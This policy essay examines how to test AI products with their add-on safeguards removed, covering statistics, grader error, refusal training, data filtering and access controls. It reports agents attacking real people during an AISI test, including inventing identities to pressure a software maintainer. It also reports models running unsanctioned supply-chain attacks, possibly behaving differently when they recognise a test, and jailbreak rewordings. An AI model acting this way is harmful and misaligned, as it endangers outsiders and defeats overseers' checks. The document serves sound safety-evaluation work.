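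Some supporters would accept a ban on open release in some cases. Bowen and colleagues consider open release "clearly unsafe" once a model without safeguards has dangerous abilities. Opponents reply that a ban would hurt people who rely on open models, including researchers who need to examine how a model works and defenders whose legitimate requests are refused by closed models. It would also do little about developers in countries that don't adopt the standard. The debate would be more useful if both sides focused on the ability level at which the rule should begin rather than on whether it is a ban.

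The European Commission's Code has two provisions that could help set that level. It requires safeguards robust enough against attacks such as fine-tuning and jailbreaks, given how the developer releases the model. A company that publishes its weights therefore has to consider altered copies, but it doesn't have to reach a fixed score. The Code also exempts a model from its security measures against theft if a more capable model is already available for download. A minimum-score rule could similarly apply the fine-tuning test only to models more capable than any already available for download.

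This would avoid banning a model that adds little to the existing danger. But each release by a developer the standard doesn't cover would raise the threshold at which the rule applies, so the least careful developer in the world would end up setting that threshold for everyone else.

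## Run the test with safeguards removed

A reporting rule, a minimum score and a single-failure rule all require someone to switch off a product's add-on safeguards and count the harmful answers. If the tester is careless, the count may be unreliable. If the model can act on the internet, the test can also harm people who aren't involved in it.

### The steps in order

Take the garden chain's assistant again, with three add-ons: a system prompt, an input classifier and an output classifier.

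1. Fix the model version. A provider may update a model without changing its name, so the tester should ask for a dated version and write down every setting.
2. Confirm that each add-on is off. The provider's logs should show which classifiers ran on each request and which model answered it, since some products pass blocked requests to another model.
3. Choose the prompts and the grading rules before seeing any answers. Some of the prompts should be ordinary pesticide questions, so that the tester can count wrongful refusals too.
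4. Run the full stack and the baseline on the same prompts, in mixed order, so that any change at the provider's end affects both. Hundreds of dangerous requests from one account may also get it flagged, which makes some models stricter, so the tester should ask the provider to keep the account's status constant.
5. Run a helpful-only version to measure what the model can do.
6. Report each rate, the differences between them and the margin of error, and keep the records for an auditor.

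### How many runs it takes

Three add-ons that can each be on or off give eight combinations, or 2,400 runs at 300 prompts per combination. Testing all on, all off and each one off alone takes five combinations, or 1,500 runs, and omits the three with exactly two add-ons off. If the two classifiers share a server, they could fail together, so the tester should also include the combination with both off. Testing the helpful-only model both alone and behind all the add-ons would take another 600 runs.

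If a model gave harmful answers 1% of the time, a tester would still have about a 5% chance (0.99 to the power of 300) of seeing none in 300 runs. A test with no harmful answers in 300 runs therefore rules out only rates above about 1%, at 95% confidence. That may be good enough for questions about slug pellets, but for nerve agents a regulator might want to rule out anything above 0.1%, which takes about 3,000 runs without a harmful answer.

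This arithmetic assumes that the runs are independent, but asking thirty questions in ten wordings each does not give 300 independent tests. A standard correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of runs per question and r measures how alike their results are, from 0 to 1. With 100 questions run five times each and r at 0.5, the 500 runs count as only about 167 independent runs. Finding no harmful answers would then rule out rates above 1.8%, rather than above 0.6%.

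The garden assistant's invented results, from 200 requests per version, show what the uncertainty does to a verdict.

| Version | Harmful answers out of 200 | Rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All add-ons on | 2 | 1% | 0.3–3.6% |
| System prompt off | 5 | 2.5% | 1.1–5.7% |
| Input classifier off | 9 | 4.5% | 2.4–8.3% |
| Output classifier off | 14 | 7% | 4.2–11.4% |
| All add-ons off | 70 | 35% | 29–42% |
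| Helpful-only, all add-ons on | 12 | 6% | 3.5–10.2% |
| Helpful-only, all add-ons off | 180 | 90% | 85–93% |

The gap between 1% and 35% is far too large to be due to chance. The single-failure result is less certain, because the worst case, 7%, is below the 10% limit but its range extends to 11.4%. A standard has to specify whether the measured rate or the top of the range must be below the limit. If the top of the range must be, this product fails with 200 requests but would pass with 1,000 at the same measured rate. The test also doesn't show which classifier matters more, because the difference between 4.5% and 7% is well within the margin of error.

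Chat answers are quick to test. If a person takes two minutes to grade each one, 1,500 answers take 50 hours. Testing agents takes much more time and money. In December 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) published the results of a hacking test on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. The median run by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). At that price, 1,500 runs would cost about $252,000.

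Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs conducted by the AI Security Institute (AISI). Twelve successes are enough to show that a model has an ability, but the same number of runs without a harmful act would be weak evidence of safety, because the true rate of harmful acts could still be as high as 22%. AISI has released a tool that spends more runs where results are uncertain and stops where they have settled, which should help reduce the cost of testing.

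### Gaps that researchers have measured

Three published measurements come close to this design, although none of them compares one product with and without its add-ons on the same prompts.

FAR.AI built a toolkit that removes the trained refusals from open-weight models and measures how the models' "effective dangerous capability" changes. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, calculate this by multiplying a model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology by the share of dangerous biology requests it complies with. The safety gap is the increase in effective dangerous capability after the refusals are removed.

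Suppose a small model answers 40% of the questions correctly and a large one 75%. Both comply with 10% of dangerous requests before their safeguards are removed and 90% after. If the score is accuracy times compliance, the small model's rises from 4% to 36%, a gap of 32 points. The large model's rises from 7.5% to 67.5%, a gap of 60 points, although its refusal training was just as good.

Dombrowski and colleagues found this pattern in Meta's Llama 3 models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Larger models answered more accurately, and copies with their safeguards removed complied far more often than the originals. The gap between the originals and the altered copies widened with model size. So if a developer's refusal training stays only as good as last year's, more depends on it with each more capable model.

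The toolkit's question sets are small, and the score needs careful reading because a model that knew nothing and refused nothing would still get 25% by guessing at random on four-choice questions. The toolkit also compares a baseline with something like a helpful-only model, because a downloaded Llama comes with no add-ons. For the garden assistant, that comparison is between 35% and 90%.

MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, varies the prompts without changing the safeguards. Its *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* measures a "resilience gap", the difference between a system's safety score on hazardous prompts and its score in a second round that uses a standard set of jailbreaks. Jailbreaks lowered the average safety score of 39 text models by 19.81 percentage points, and 35 of those models received a lower grade. Five systems that also accept images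 lost 25.27 points on average.

MLCommons leaves safeguards as they are in its first round, which it calls a "baseline", but a standard on optional safeguards needs a baseline with them disabled. Two MLCommons practices are still worth copying. The same version of the same grader judges both rounds, and the testers keep the datasets, configurations, run logs and grader versions for auditors. A developer could run both rounds with the optional safeguards on and again with them off, to find out whether its filters or its training fail under attack.

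*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) reports AISI's tests of whether OpenAI's models would carry out supply-chain attacks without permission. In such an attack, someone plants malicious code in software that the real target uses. AISI used a pre-release version of Astra with its cyber classifiers turned off. The models were given difficult simulated hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to be on by accident. Another AI model simulated all the tools, so nothing reached a real system. AISI ran each scenario five times.

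The testers recorded how far each run went, from researching an outside party, through creating a fake identity, to trying to deliver malicious code. The headline figures count only the last stage, which Astra reached in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). These figures include attempts that the software's simulated owner blocked.

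The figures could be too low because some runs used up their budget before the model created an account. They also don't measure how often this behaviour occurs in normal use, since the researchers designed the scenarios to bring it out. There is no full-stack figure for comparison. Souly and colleagues think OpenAI's safeguards would probably have blocked much of the activity, but they didn't measure how much.

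They did measure the effect of telling the model, in one extra sentence, that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. In the ten scenarios where Astra had behaved worst in early testing, the sentence cut completed attacks from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. Opponents of a baseline rule can fairly point out that a simple instruction, which any deployer could add, prevented most of the completed attacks. Supporters can point out that four runs still ended in one. With so few runs, the remaining rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 19%, and the range is probably wider because the runs share only ten scenarios.

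In OpenAI's simulations without production safeguards, by contrast, Astra had behaved far better than Sol. Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI added a caution to the model's system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. AISI's result supports this caution. A developer that chooses all the scenarios could publish whichever ranking suits it, so someone else should choose at least some of them.

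### How a result can mislead

A supposedly unrestricted model may still refuse some questions. Suppose a helpful-only model knows the answers to 80% of a set of questions but refuses a quarter of them at random. It scores 60%, and a regulator using a 70% threshold would wrongly conclude that the model lacks the ability. Testers should count refusals separately from wrong answers. They should also check that removing the safeguards hasn't damaged the model, which would also lower its score. FAR.AI's toolkit does both by measuring compliance and the general quality of the model's writing.

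A test may understate what a model can do, even if the model never refuses. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that AISI described its Zero Energy results as the models' minimum capabilities. A larger budget, better tools or a human guide might have improved the results.

Graders make mistakes, and subtracting one rate from another doesn't cancel them out. Suppose an automated grader misses 20% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. If 35% of the garden assistant's baseline answers are harmful, the grader reports 0.35 × 80% + 0.65 × 2%, or 29.3%. If 1% of the full stack's answers are harmful, it reports 2.8%. These errors make the baseline look safer than it is, nearly triple the full stack's reported rate of harmful answers, and shrink the gap between the two from 34 percentage points to 26.5.

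The tester can correct for this if people grade a sample of the answers and find the two error rates. The corrected rate is the reported rate minus the false-alarm rate, divided by the grader's detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. Here, (29.3% − 2%) ÷ (80% − 2%) recovers the true rate of 35%. Using different graders for the two versions would be much worse, because part of the gap would come from the difference between graders. Souly and colleagues used AI graders and had people check them, but their tools sometimes missed passages in which Astra's reasoning identified the environment as simulated, because that reasoning was so different from earlier models'.

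Those passages matter because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. In November, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reported results from eight models on the supply-chain scenarios, again with cyber classifiers off.

| Developer | Model, oldest first | Runs that reached the last stage of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
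| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |

Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 seem to behave far better, but Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether they do or are just better at spotting the test. Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned a possible alignment test, one meant to check the model's conduct, in only 2% of runs, while the newer Anthropic models' reasoning did so much more often. Astra, by contrast, may look worse in the test than it is. Its reasoning stated in 89% of runs that the tool results were fabricated, and a model that treats its victims as fictional may attack more freely.

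More realistic simulations would help, but realism is hard to maintain. In an earlier AISI exercise, an open-source agent in a sealed test environment worked out which organisation was running it. Until testers can reliably hide that a model is being tested, they should report how often its reasoning mentions a test. They should be most cautious about a very low failure rate when the model often mentions being tested.

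The remaining objection is that nobody deploys the baseline, a model with its safeguards removed. This partly applies to Zero Energy, where AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching the network, and a setup error let the models start further inside it than intended. The result is evidence of what the models can do, but a poor guide to how often customers will do it with the public version. A report should therefore print each baseline rate next to the inventory's list of who can access that configuration. Someone usually can, because developers' own staff and outside testers use models with classifiers off.

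### The danger of the test itself

In July 2026 AISI was comparing two simulated networks by having AI agents try to break into them. It had turned off the models' cyber classifiers and allowed internet access so that agents could download tools as a human attacker would. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving the test systems. Some agents had targeted real people and organisations.

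AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such acts in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 committed 17 of them in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol committed the other two in one of its 35. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused. AISI stopped the tests within about an hour of discovery and has found no evidence of real-world harm, but it admits that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

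The test environment was connected to the internet by design, so no agent broke out of it. According to OpenAI, the instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but didn't explain how they could use the internet. In some runs, errors in the instructions also made the task look impossible without going out of bounds. But some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly, so these errors were not the whole cause.

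Such acts appear to be far rarer when testers intend to block internet access. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own hacking-test runs and found three cases in which models had reached the internet through setup errors and entered real organisations' systems, The Indian Express reported. The tasks and models differed, so the two counts can't be used to measure how much blocking access reduces such acts, but the three cases show that attempts to block it can fail.

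AISI announced three changes in August. Staff must now justify internet access for each test, with fine-grained controls on what agents can reach. AISI also monitors runs as they happen, using a new system that can flag or block out-of-bounds acts. Finally, staff check that each task has a legitimate solution. On 1 October the institute published an update on the security changes it had made and the work that remained. It ran Zero Energy with the internet off, so a setup error in that test exposed only more of a simulated network, which shows why the outer barrier matters.

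Better instructions do not replace these controls. Järviniemi and colleagues reconstructed the worst July run in a simulation and edited the model's notes to make it increasingly clear that the maintainer was a real person. With 16 such edits, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, although it usually said, when asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person. With an added section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Five other models also often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would cause harm. A baseline test made up only of questions could therefore pass an unsafe agent.

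Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, suggests a way to relax safeguards without exposing outsiders. The tester switches off selected safeguards inside an inner test area, while controls around it stay on and out of the agent's reach. A rule that blocks the public internet works without anyone having to predict what the agent will try. Lu adds four further protections:

- Several supervisors, human or AI, judge risky actions from different angles before they go ahead.
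- A separate checker confirms that the controls actually work.
- A monitor records what happens without letting the agent see its findings.
- A shutdown procedure also stops any programs the agent has started and any work it has scheduled or passed to others.

These protections take time and computing power, and supervisors who rely on the same wrong information can all make the same mistake. A test of single chat answers with no tools doesn't need most of them. For agents, a standard that requires testing with safeguards off should also require an outer barrier that someone has checked before the first run. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* describes a similar step in Britain, where planned amendments to a cybersecurity bill would cover reports of serious AI incidents and near misses.

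### Who can get access

Anyone with enough computing power can run a baseline test on an open-weight model. To test a hosted model, an outside tester needs the provider to switch off the safeguards that customers can't disable, and providers mostly do this under voluntary agreements. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes agreements with AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

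CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, is a good argument for letting testers see how layers of protection work together. The team had early access to the product and later found two security flaws in the released version. Other protections at first seemed to make the flaws useless to an attacker, but the team then combined the flaws with an attack on the AI model itself and succeeded about half the time.

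Testers can quickly lose access that developers grant voluntarily. In September 2026, the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold their newest models from AISI until American authorities had tested them. An unnamed US official called this the policy for every new frontier model from an American company, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). By then, Anthropic had already kept Mythos 5.1 from British testers.

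On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the US government had reversed the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He added that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", as The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reported. By November AISI's researchers were publishing results for Mythos 5.1 with its cyber classifiers off.

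American testers also depend on voluntary arrangements, and Cybersecurity Dive reported that it was unclear what testing standards CAISI would apply. A compulsory baseline test can't depend on goodwill. The standard could require developers to give approved testers a version with the optional safeguards off. If a government or a developer blocks that, the developer could run the test itself, with an outsider choosing the prompts and checking the logs. This is weaker because the outsider has to trust that the logs are complete, but fewer people have access to the unprotected version. Approval should depend on how well testers can contain the systems they test as well as on their expertise, since one of the most experienced testers in the world was handling the agents in the July incident.

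## Build protection that remains when add-ons are gone

A minimum baseline score makes sense only if developers can reach it. They probably can for plainly worded dangerous requests, since some small open-weight models with no add-ons already give harmful answers less than 10% of the time, at least by one grader's count. Many models do much worse when someone rewords the same requests. Protection is hardest to preserve in altered copies of open-weight models. The best results there come from models that never learned the dangerous material, though even these models can learn it later.

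### Trained refusals

Developers typically teach a model to refuse by showing it dangerous requests paired with refusals, then scoring the model's own answers and reinforcing the better ones. The Allen Institute for AI publishes its OLMo 3 models at several stages of training, so outsiders can measure what each stage adds. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested versions with 7 billion parameters on two public sets of harmful requests, SORRY-Bench and AILuminate. OLMo comes without add-ons, so the results are close to those of a baseline test.

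| OLMo 3 version | Unsafe answers, SORRY-Bench | Unsafe answers, AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Before it learns to answer as an assistant | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| After training on example answers | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Final standard version | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Final version trained to reason at length | 7.6% | 15.3% |

Training on example answers produces nearly all the improvement, and later stages undo some of it. The final standard version would meet a 10% limit on both sets, but only narrowly on AILuminate, where the reasoning version would fail.

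These figures come from one AI grader, which judged whether each answer gave real help with the harmful request. SORRY-Bench's own grader applies a different rule and counted 24.1% of the final standard version's answers as fulfilling the request, compared with 3.9% under the first grader. By SORRY-Bench's count, even GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 fulfilled 17% to 23% of the requests. A standard with a 10% limit also has to name the grader, because the choice can decide whether a model passes.

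Wording matters even more. The researchers rewrote the SORRY-Bench requests in 20 styles, keeping the harmful aim. With the most effective style, the share of requests that Alibaba's small Qwen2.5-1.5B fulfilled rose from 13.1% to 91.5%. The share rose from 23.2% to 58.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, and only from 17.0% to 26.1% for GPT-5.5. The researchers accessed the last two through their developers' APIs, so filters may have lowered their rates. A developer could easily pass a test of plain requests with a model that complies when a user rephrases them. The test set therefore needs reworded requests, and a limit that is realistic for plain requests may be unachievable for reworded ones.

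Refusals can also weaken when a developer improves something else. Alibaba's Qwen3 models have an optional thinking mode, in which the model reasons in writing before it answers. Switching it on raised the rate of unsafe answers at all four sizes tested, from 31.7% to 40.8% in the worst case, although the increase in the largest model could be due to chance. The model's weights are the same in both modes. A baseline test should therefore cover both, since the user of a downloaded model can choose either.

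### Training with a safety prompt and testing without it

Latif and colleagues tried to use a safety system prompt during training to teach a model to refuse even after a deployer deletes the prompt. They worked on VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model that the Chinese company Weibo built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B. The reasoning training seems to have made the model less safe. Without a safety prompt, 15.4% of VibeThinker's responses were unsafe, compared with 10.5% for Qwen.

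The prompt is useful in training because it gets the model to refuse some of the time, and training can reinforce those refusals. If every attempt at a request were unsafe, the model couldn't learn from that request because there would be no better attempt to reinforce.

The team's method, called ESPG, makes 30 slightly altered copies of the model in each round and scores their responses, rewarding refusals of harmful requests and useful answers to harmless ones. It then shifts the model towards the copies that scored best. It also pulls the model back towards its original weights, which is meant to preserve its other abilities. The training set had only 30 requests, half of them harmful.

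For comparison, the researchers trained one version without the pull towards the original weights and another with GRPO, a widely used method that reinforces the better of several answers to the same request. The GRPO version learned nothing from the 30 requests, so they gave it 1,000. They trained all three versions with the safety prompt present, then removed it for the final test, in which they gave each version 200 harmful requests, repeating each request eight times.

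| Version of VibeThinker-3B | Average training score with the prompt (0 to 1) | Unsafe responses without the prompt | Maths problems solved, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | Not trained | 15.4% | 186 |
| ESPG | About 0.8 | 9.9% | 185 |
| ESPG without the pull to the original | About 0.8 | 13.8% | 183 |
| GRPO | 0.86 | 15.2% | 176 |

GRPO had the best score with the system prompt present but showed no detectable improvement without it. A developer who looked only at the training scores would have picked the version that improved least without the prompt. This is good evidence for testing without the system prompt, whether or not one supports a minimum score. The result doesn't prove that ESPG is the better method, because the two versions used different training sets and amounts of practice.

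The study also does not measure how much protection the prompt provides. For tests with the prompt, it reports average scores that combine safety and helpfulness, but no rate of unsafe responses to compare with the 15.4% and 9.9%. To find out, a developer would have to test the model on the same requests before and after training, with and without the prompt.

The results also call for caution because the team trained each version only once and used the same AI model to grade both the training and the final test. Earlier trial runs had used the same 200 test requests. The ESPG version would meet a 10% limit by only a tenth of a percentage point, far less than the margin of error.

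The trained model seems to have lost little useful ability, solving one fewer maths problem out of 200. But the researchers did not measure how often it refuses harmless requests, the side effect that would matter most to the garden chain's customers. They cite earlier work in which safety training made models refuse too many of these requests. Without that measurement, the 9.9% could partly reflect a general increase in refusals.

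### Leaving hazardous material out of the training data

Filtering the training data is meant to stop a model from learning a dangerous ability, whereas refusals leave the ability in place. For *Deep Ignorance*, researchers from EleutherAI, the AI Security Institute and Oxford trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. A program first searched every document for listed terms related to biological threats. More than 90% of documents contained too few of these terms to need a closer look. In the strictest version, the researchers removed all the documents that did need one. In a milder version, they used a classifier in the last stage of training to keep harmless biology texts. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing power as training.

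The filtered models did no better than chance on questions about hazardous biology that didn't list possible answers. They did somewhat better on multiple-choice questions, where a model can sometimes guess from the options. Filtering didn't reduce unrelated abilities, but the researchers had stopped training before the models could compete with others of their size, so the experiment can't show how much ability a leading model would lose.

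The filtered models resisted 300 million tokens of further training, more than ten times what the best methods applied after training could withstand. The researchers don't consider this a large amount. Each attempt took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and anyone who can do that much can do more. The researchers expect good data to be harder to get than computing time. The dataset they used and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to make, even though the contents were fairly harmless. An expert in biological weapons might be able to assemble better data, but would also have less need of the model.

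Filtering also protected against ordinary, well-meant changes. After the researchers trained their models further on Wikipedia text unrelated to biological threats, the filtered models still lacked the hazardous knowledge. Circuit breaking, an older method that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of hazardous text, quickly stopped working. If the garden chain fine-tuned a downloaded model protected by circuit breaking on its plant catalogue, it could lose that protection without meaning to or noticing.

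The researchers also measured filtering's main limit, which is that a model can still use hazardous information supplied to it. They wrote 1,000 questions and asked each one with and without a scientific abstract containing the answer. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. This matters for products that search the web, although a person who can find the right abstract can also read it. Adding circuit breaking stopped the models from using the abstracts, but no combination of methods withstood both further training and supplied information.

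That weakness could be useful in a hosted product. A developer could keep the dangerous knowledge out of the model and store it in a separate library that only vetted researchers can consult. Most add-ons make a product more dangerous when they fail, but if this library failed, the model would have less information to draw on, so the product would do well in a single-failure test.

Later work suggests that filtering may work better in larger models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Rathi and Radford, which found that filtering removed more of the unwanted ability as models grew, up to 1.8 billion parameters. Those models are still tiny by current standards. The AI Security Institute also has doubts about how durable filtering is in protein models, so the result may not carry over to specialised biology models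 either.

### Training meant to make protection hard to remove

Researchers have also tried to build models that resist attempts to restore a dangerous ability. Most early methods modified a model that was already trained, and other teams could usually undo them within a few hundred steps of further training. According to *Deep Ignorance*, this is probably because such methods leave most of the model's knowledge in place and only block access to it. Claims of resistance from that period now have little practical relevance.

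A newer approach starts during training. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They trained models with up to about 1 billion parameters and left out the most medical fifth of the training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they added one step that trained the model to be worse at predicting some of the omitted medical documents. The ordinary steps that followed repaired most of the damage to other subjects.

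To measure resistance, the researchers counted how many tokens of medical text each model needed in later training to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. The table gives these counts in millions. The third column is for a filtered model that also went through RMU, a common method for suppressing knowledge after training.

| Parameters | Filtering alone | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with suppression during training |
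|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

In the largest model, suppression during training multiplied the amount of text needed by about 20, and its advantage grew with each increase in model size. RMU added little at any size. But every method failed before the test ended, and the amounts of text are small. 100,000 tokens is about one novel, and 2.09 million is about 20 novels, or 0.01% of the largest model's original training data.

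The side effects are mostly in neighbouring subjects. Glarou and Jaggi measured how much worse each model became at predicting the correct answers to test questions. For the largest model with suppression, the loss in biology was about a seventh as large as the loss in medicine. With filtering alone, both losses were smaller, but the loss in biology was about a third as large as the loss in medicine. The loss in general knowledge was much smaller in both cases. A developer who protected against biological weapons this way should expect the model to be somewhat worse at ordinary biology.

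Filtering held out against 300 million tokens in one study and gave way after 0.1 million in the other, but the studies used different models, subjects and definitions of failure. Glarou and Jaggi measured when a model could predict medical text as well as an unfiltered one, which it may manage by picking up the vocabulary and style. *Deep Ignorance* tested whether a model could answer questions. Even in *DETER*, the suppressed models were still behind the filtered ones on medical questions when the longest attacks ended, long after they had caught up on predicting text. A rule that protection must survive a certain number of tokens would therefore mean very little unless it also specified the training material and the test of recovered ability.

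A standard could reasonably require developers to measure and report how much further training their protection withstands, but the evidence doesn't yet support a fixed minimum. The best result for a language model of useful size comes from one project on one subject, and nobody has shown that suppression during training works in today's leading models, which have far more than 1 billion parameters.

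### Testing the worst case before releasing weights

A developer can't recall downloaded copies of a model, but before release it can try to find out what the worst modified copies might do. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this for gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025. OpenAI went beyond removing refusals and trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as a well-funded attacker might. The model could also browse the web during the biology training, so the test allowed for information that a model trained on filtered data would lack but could look up.

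In OpenAI's tests, the altered model did worse than o3, a hosted model that the company had judged to be below its "High" level of danger in both subjects. The altered model was only slightly ahead of other open-weight models in biology, and it did not advance the state of the art much overall. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the original model.

This test is much harder than the baseline because trained refusals provide no protection in it. A developer of open-weight models needs the baseline result to assess the risk from careless deployers and the worst-case result to assess the risk from determined attackers.

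A worst-case test can show that a model is dangerous but can't prove that it is safe, because someone may later find a better way to train it. *Deep Ignorance* makes the same point about its own attacks. OpenAI also chose the threshold, did the training and made the decision itself, so a standard would need an outsider to check at least that the company had tried hard enough. A comparison with rival open-weight models offers little reassurance if those rivals are unsafe.

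The test is also expensive. A company that can train a leading model can afford it, but a university group that publishes a small one may not be able to. For small models, a standard could accept evidence that costs less to produce, such as a passing result from a more capable model in the same family.

Whoever changes a model after release should be required to test it again. Alibaba could have tested Qwen2.5-3B perfectly and still known nothing about VibeThinker, the version Weibo trained and published. Weibo is in the developer's position for that version, so it should be responsible for testing it.

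### Why biology and cybersecurity need different pass marks

*Deep Ignorance* offers a possible reason why filtering training data works better on specialised knowledge than on tendencies such as toxicity. Specialised facts, perhaps including much of what it takes to make a biological weapon, appear in a small share of documents, while a model can show a tendency without precise knowledge. Two other teams found that models trained on data filtered for toxic content were sometimes easier to manipulate after safety training than models trained on unfiltered data. They suggested that a model may need to see examples of bad behaviour to learn to avoid it. This explanation is speculative, but it fits the results so far.

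Skill at finding software flaws probably comes from reading a great deal of ordinary code and learning to reason about what it does. A developer could leave collections of attack tools out of the training data, but a model that understands programs well could still work out many attacks for itself. Removing enough code to prevent this would ruin the model for programmers.

That leaves refusals. Developers can train a model to refuse requests for help attacking a named hospital, but when someone submits code and asks for its flaws, the request doesn't show whether they wrote the code or plan to attack it. That information mostly comes from add-ons, such as account checks and trusted-access programmes.

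| Type of harm | Can developers leave it out of training? | Suitable requirement for built-in protection |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Partly, if it depends on specialised facts | A limit on what the model can do, even after a stated amount of further training |
| Cyberattacks | Hardly, without losing defensive skill | Refusal of clearly malicious requests, with a limit on refusals of security work |
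| Dangerous household chemistry | No, because safety advice needs the same facts | Refusal of requests that state a harmful aim |
| Hateful or abusive answers | Filtering alone seems unreliable | Refusal, tested with reworded requests |

If a single pass mark were strict enough to be useful against biological weapons, a model that is good at cybersecurity could pass only by refusing much of the work that defenders need. A mark loose enough to allow that work would let through models with biological knowledge that the developer could have left out.

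Agents add a problem that filtering can't address. In the AI Security Institute's simulations, Mythos 5 kept attacking a software project even though it said, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person. The model had the information it needed but lacked restraint, which is a tendency. Developers can try to train restraint the way they train refusals, but people writing a standard should expect the same weakness. Restraint that holds in the situations used for training may fail in ones that look different.

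## Keep safeguards from being switched off

The main alternative to a baseline requirement is to rely on optional safeguards and restrict who can disable them. BMW similarly proposed seat-belt interlocks in place of the unbelted crash test. This approach is more likely to work for AI providers, because they run many of the safeguards on their own servers, where customers can't tamper with them.

The earlier calculation shows how effective such a lock must be to match the baseline rule. With its invented rates, the average is 0.1% + 1.9% × d, where d is the share of requests that arrive without add-ons. The baseline rule lowered the average to 0.12% for ordinary use and 0.34% for malicious requests. To match it, a lock would have to cut d from 5% to about 1% for ordinary use and from 60% to about 13% for malicious requests. No lock can reach the malicious-request target if more than 13% of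 those requests go to downloaded models.

### Defaults, warnings and logs

The weakest option is a safe default, where a filter runs until someone turns it off. The developer pays for the computing and loses a few customers to false alarms. The default protects deployers who never change their settings, but it fails as soon as a programmer turns the filter off to meet a deadline. A provider could make the filter come back on after a fixed period, much as a car's stability control comes back on the next time the car starts. To check a default, an auditor should open a new account, change nothing and send a test prompt. The provider should also disclose how much of its traffic still runs on the default.

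A provider can warn anyone who turns off a filter and log who did it and when. People learn to click through warnings, and a log prevents nothing unless someone reads it. Storing the log is cheap, but the deployer has to pay someone to read it, and users lose some privacy if it includes their requests. An auditor should switch off a filter on a test deployment and see how long it takes anyone to ask why. The administrator who controls the filter should not be able to edit the log.

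### Written approval

Customers need Microsoft's approval to turn off filters on Azure, fully or partly, or to change Microsoft's monitoring for abuse. Only customers with a Microsoft account team, or in an eligible programme, can apply.

Microsoft pays for the reviews, but they also disadvantage customers who can't get one. A small charity without an account manager can't apply, however good its reason. *Azure Open AI- Content filtering* (Mihaylova, 2023), a post on Microsoft's support forum, describes a customer building a bot that people in danger could use to report abuse. The filters reacted to words such as "fight" and "sex", which are hard to avoid in such reports. At the time, the application allowed modified filters only for internal users, which would have excluded the people the bot was for.

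Approval fails when a firm describes one use and later adds another. Under Microsoft's version, any customer can also weaken a filter substantially without approval by changing its threshold. A standard should therefore require approval for any setting below a stated level. An auditor should compare the application with the current settings and use, check when the approval expires, and ask how many applications the provider has refused.

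Whoever approves a request to remove a filter also needs to know how the model behaves without it. If the garden chain asks to remove its add-ons, the reviewer should know that the model then gives harmful answers to 35% of dangerous requests. An approval scheme therefore needs someone to measure this baseline, even if the standard sets no pass mark for it.

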